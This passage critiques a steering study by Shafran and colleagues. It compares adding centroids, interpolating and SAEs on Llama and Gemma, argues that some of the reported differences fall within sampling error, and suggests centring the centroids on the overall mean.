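Adding the centroids halved their score, a difference of nearly five standard errors. The SAEs' score fell from 0.195 to 0.177 under interpolation, which Shafran and colleagues describe as sharply worse, but the drop is well within sampling error. The gap between the better versions of the two methods, 0.24 and 0.195, is also well within sampling error. It is much smaller than the doubling in the main results, perhaps because those compare medians and these are means. Both averages are low on a scale that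 goes up to 2.

Adding centroids may have given poor results because each centroid includes the mean shared by all activations. Suppose this mean is (10, 0), the centroid is (10, 2) and the current activation is (10, 0). Interpolating with α = 0.5 gives (10, 1), which moves towards the concept. Adding half the centroid gives (15, 1), which moves just as far towards the concept but also increases the shared part by half. Subtracting the overall mean from each centroid before adding it would avoid this. If these centred directions worked as well as interpolation, the useful part of the centroid would be its direction from the mean, which a global method could also use.

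The large steering test used only centroids, and the evidence for loadings is a set of examples. In Llama, moving towards the centroid of the film-genre region promotes words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". One of the region's loadings promotes "fantasy" and "tale", and another promotes "detective" and "espionage". In Gemma, a component for the word "developing" has separate loadings for symptoms, countries and drugs. Shafran and colleagues present these examples as qualitative evidence, because a single loading need not align with the main direction of variation in its region. They also found that loadings often promote their subtopic even when the activation lies outside the region, in which case a loading works much like a direction in a global dictionary.
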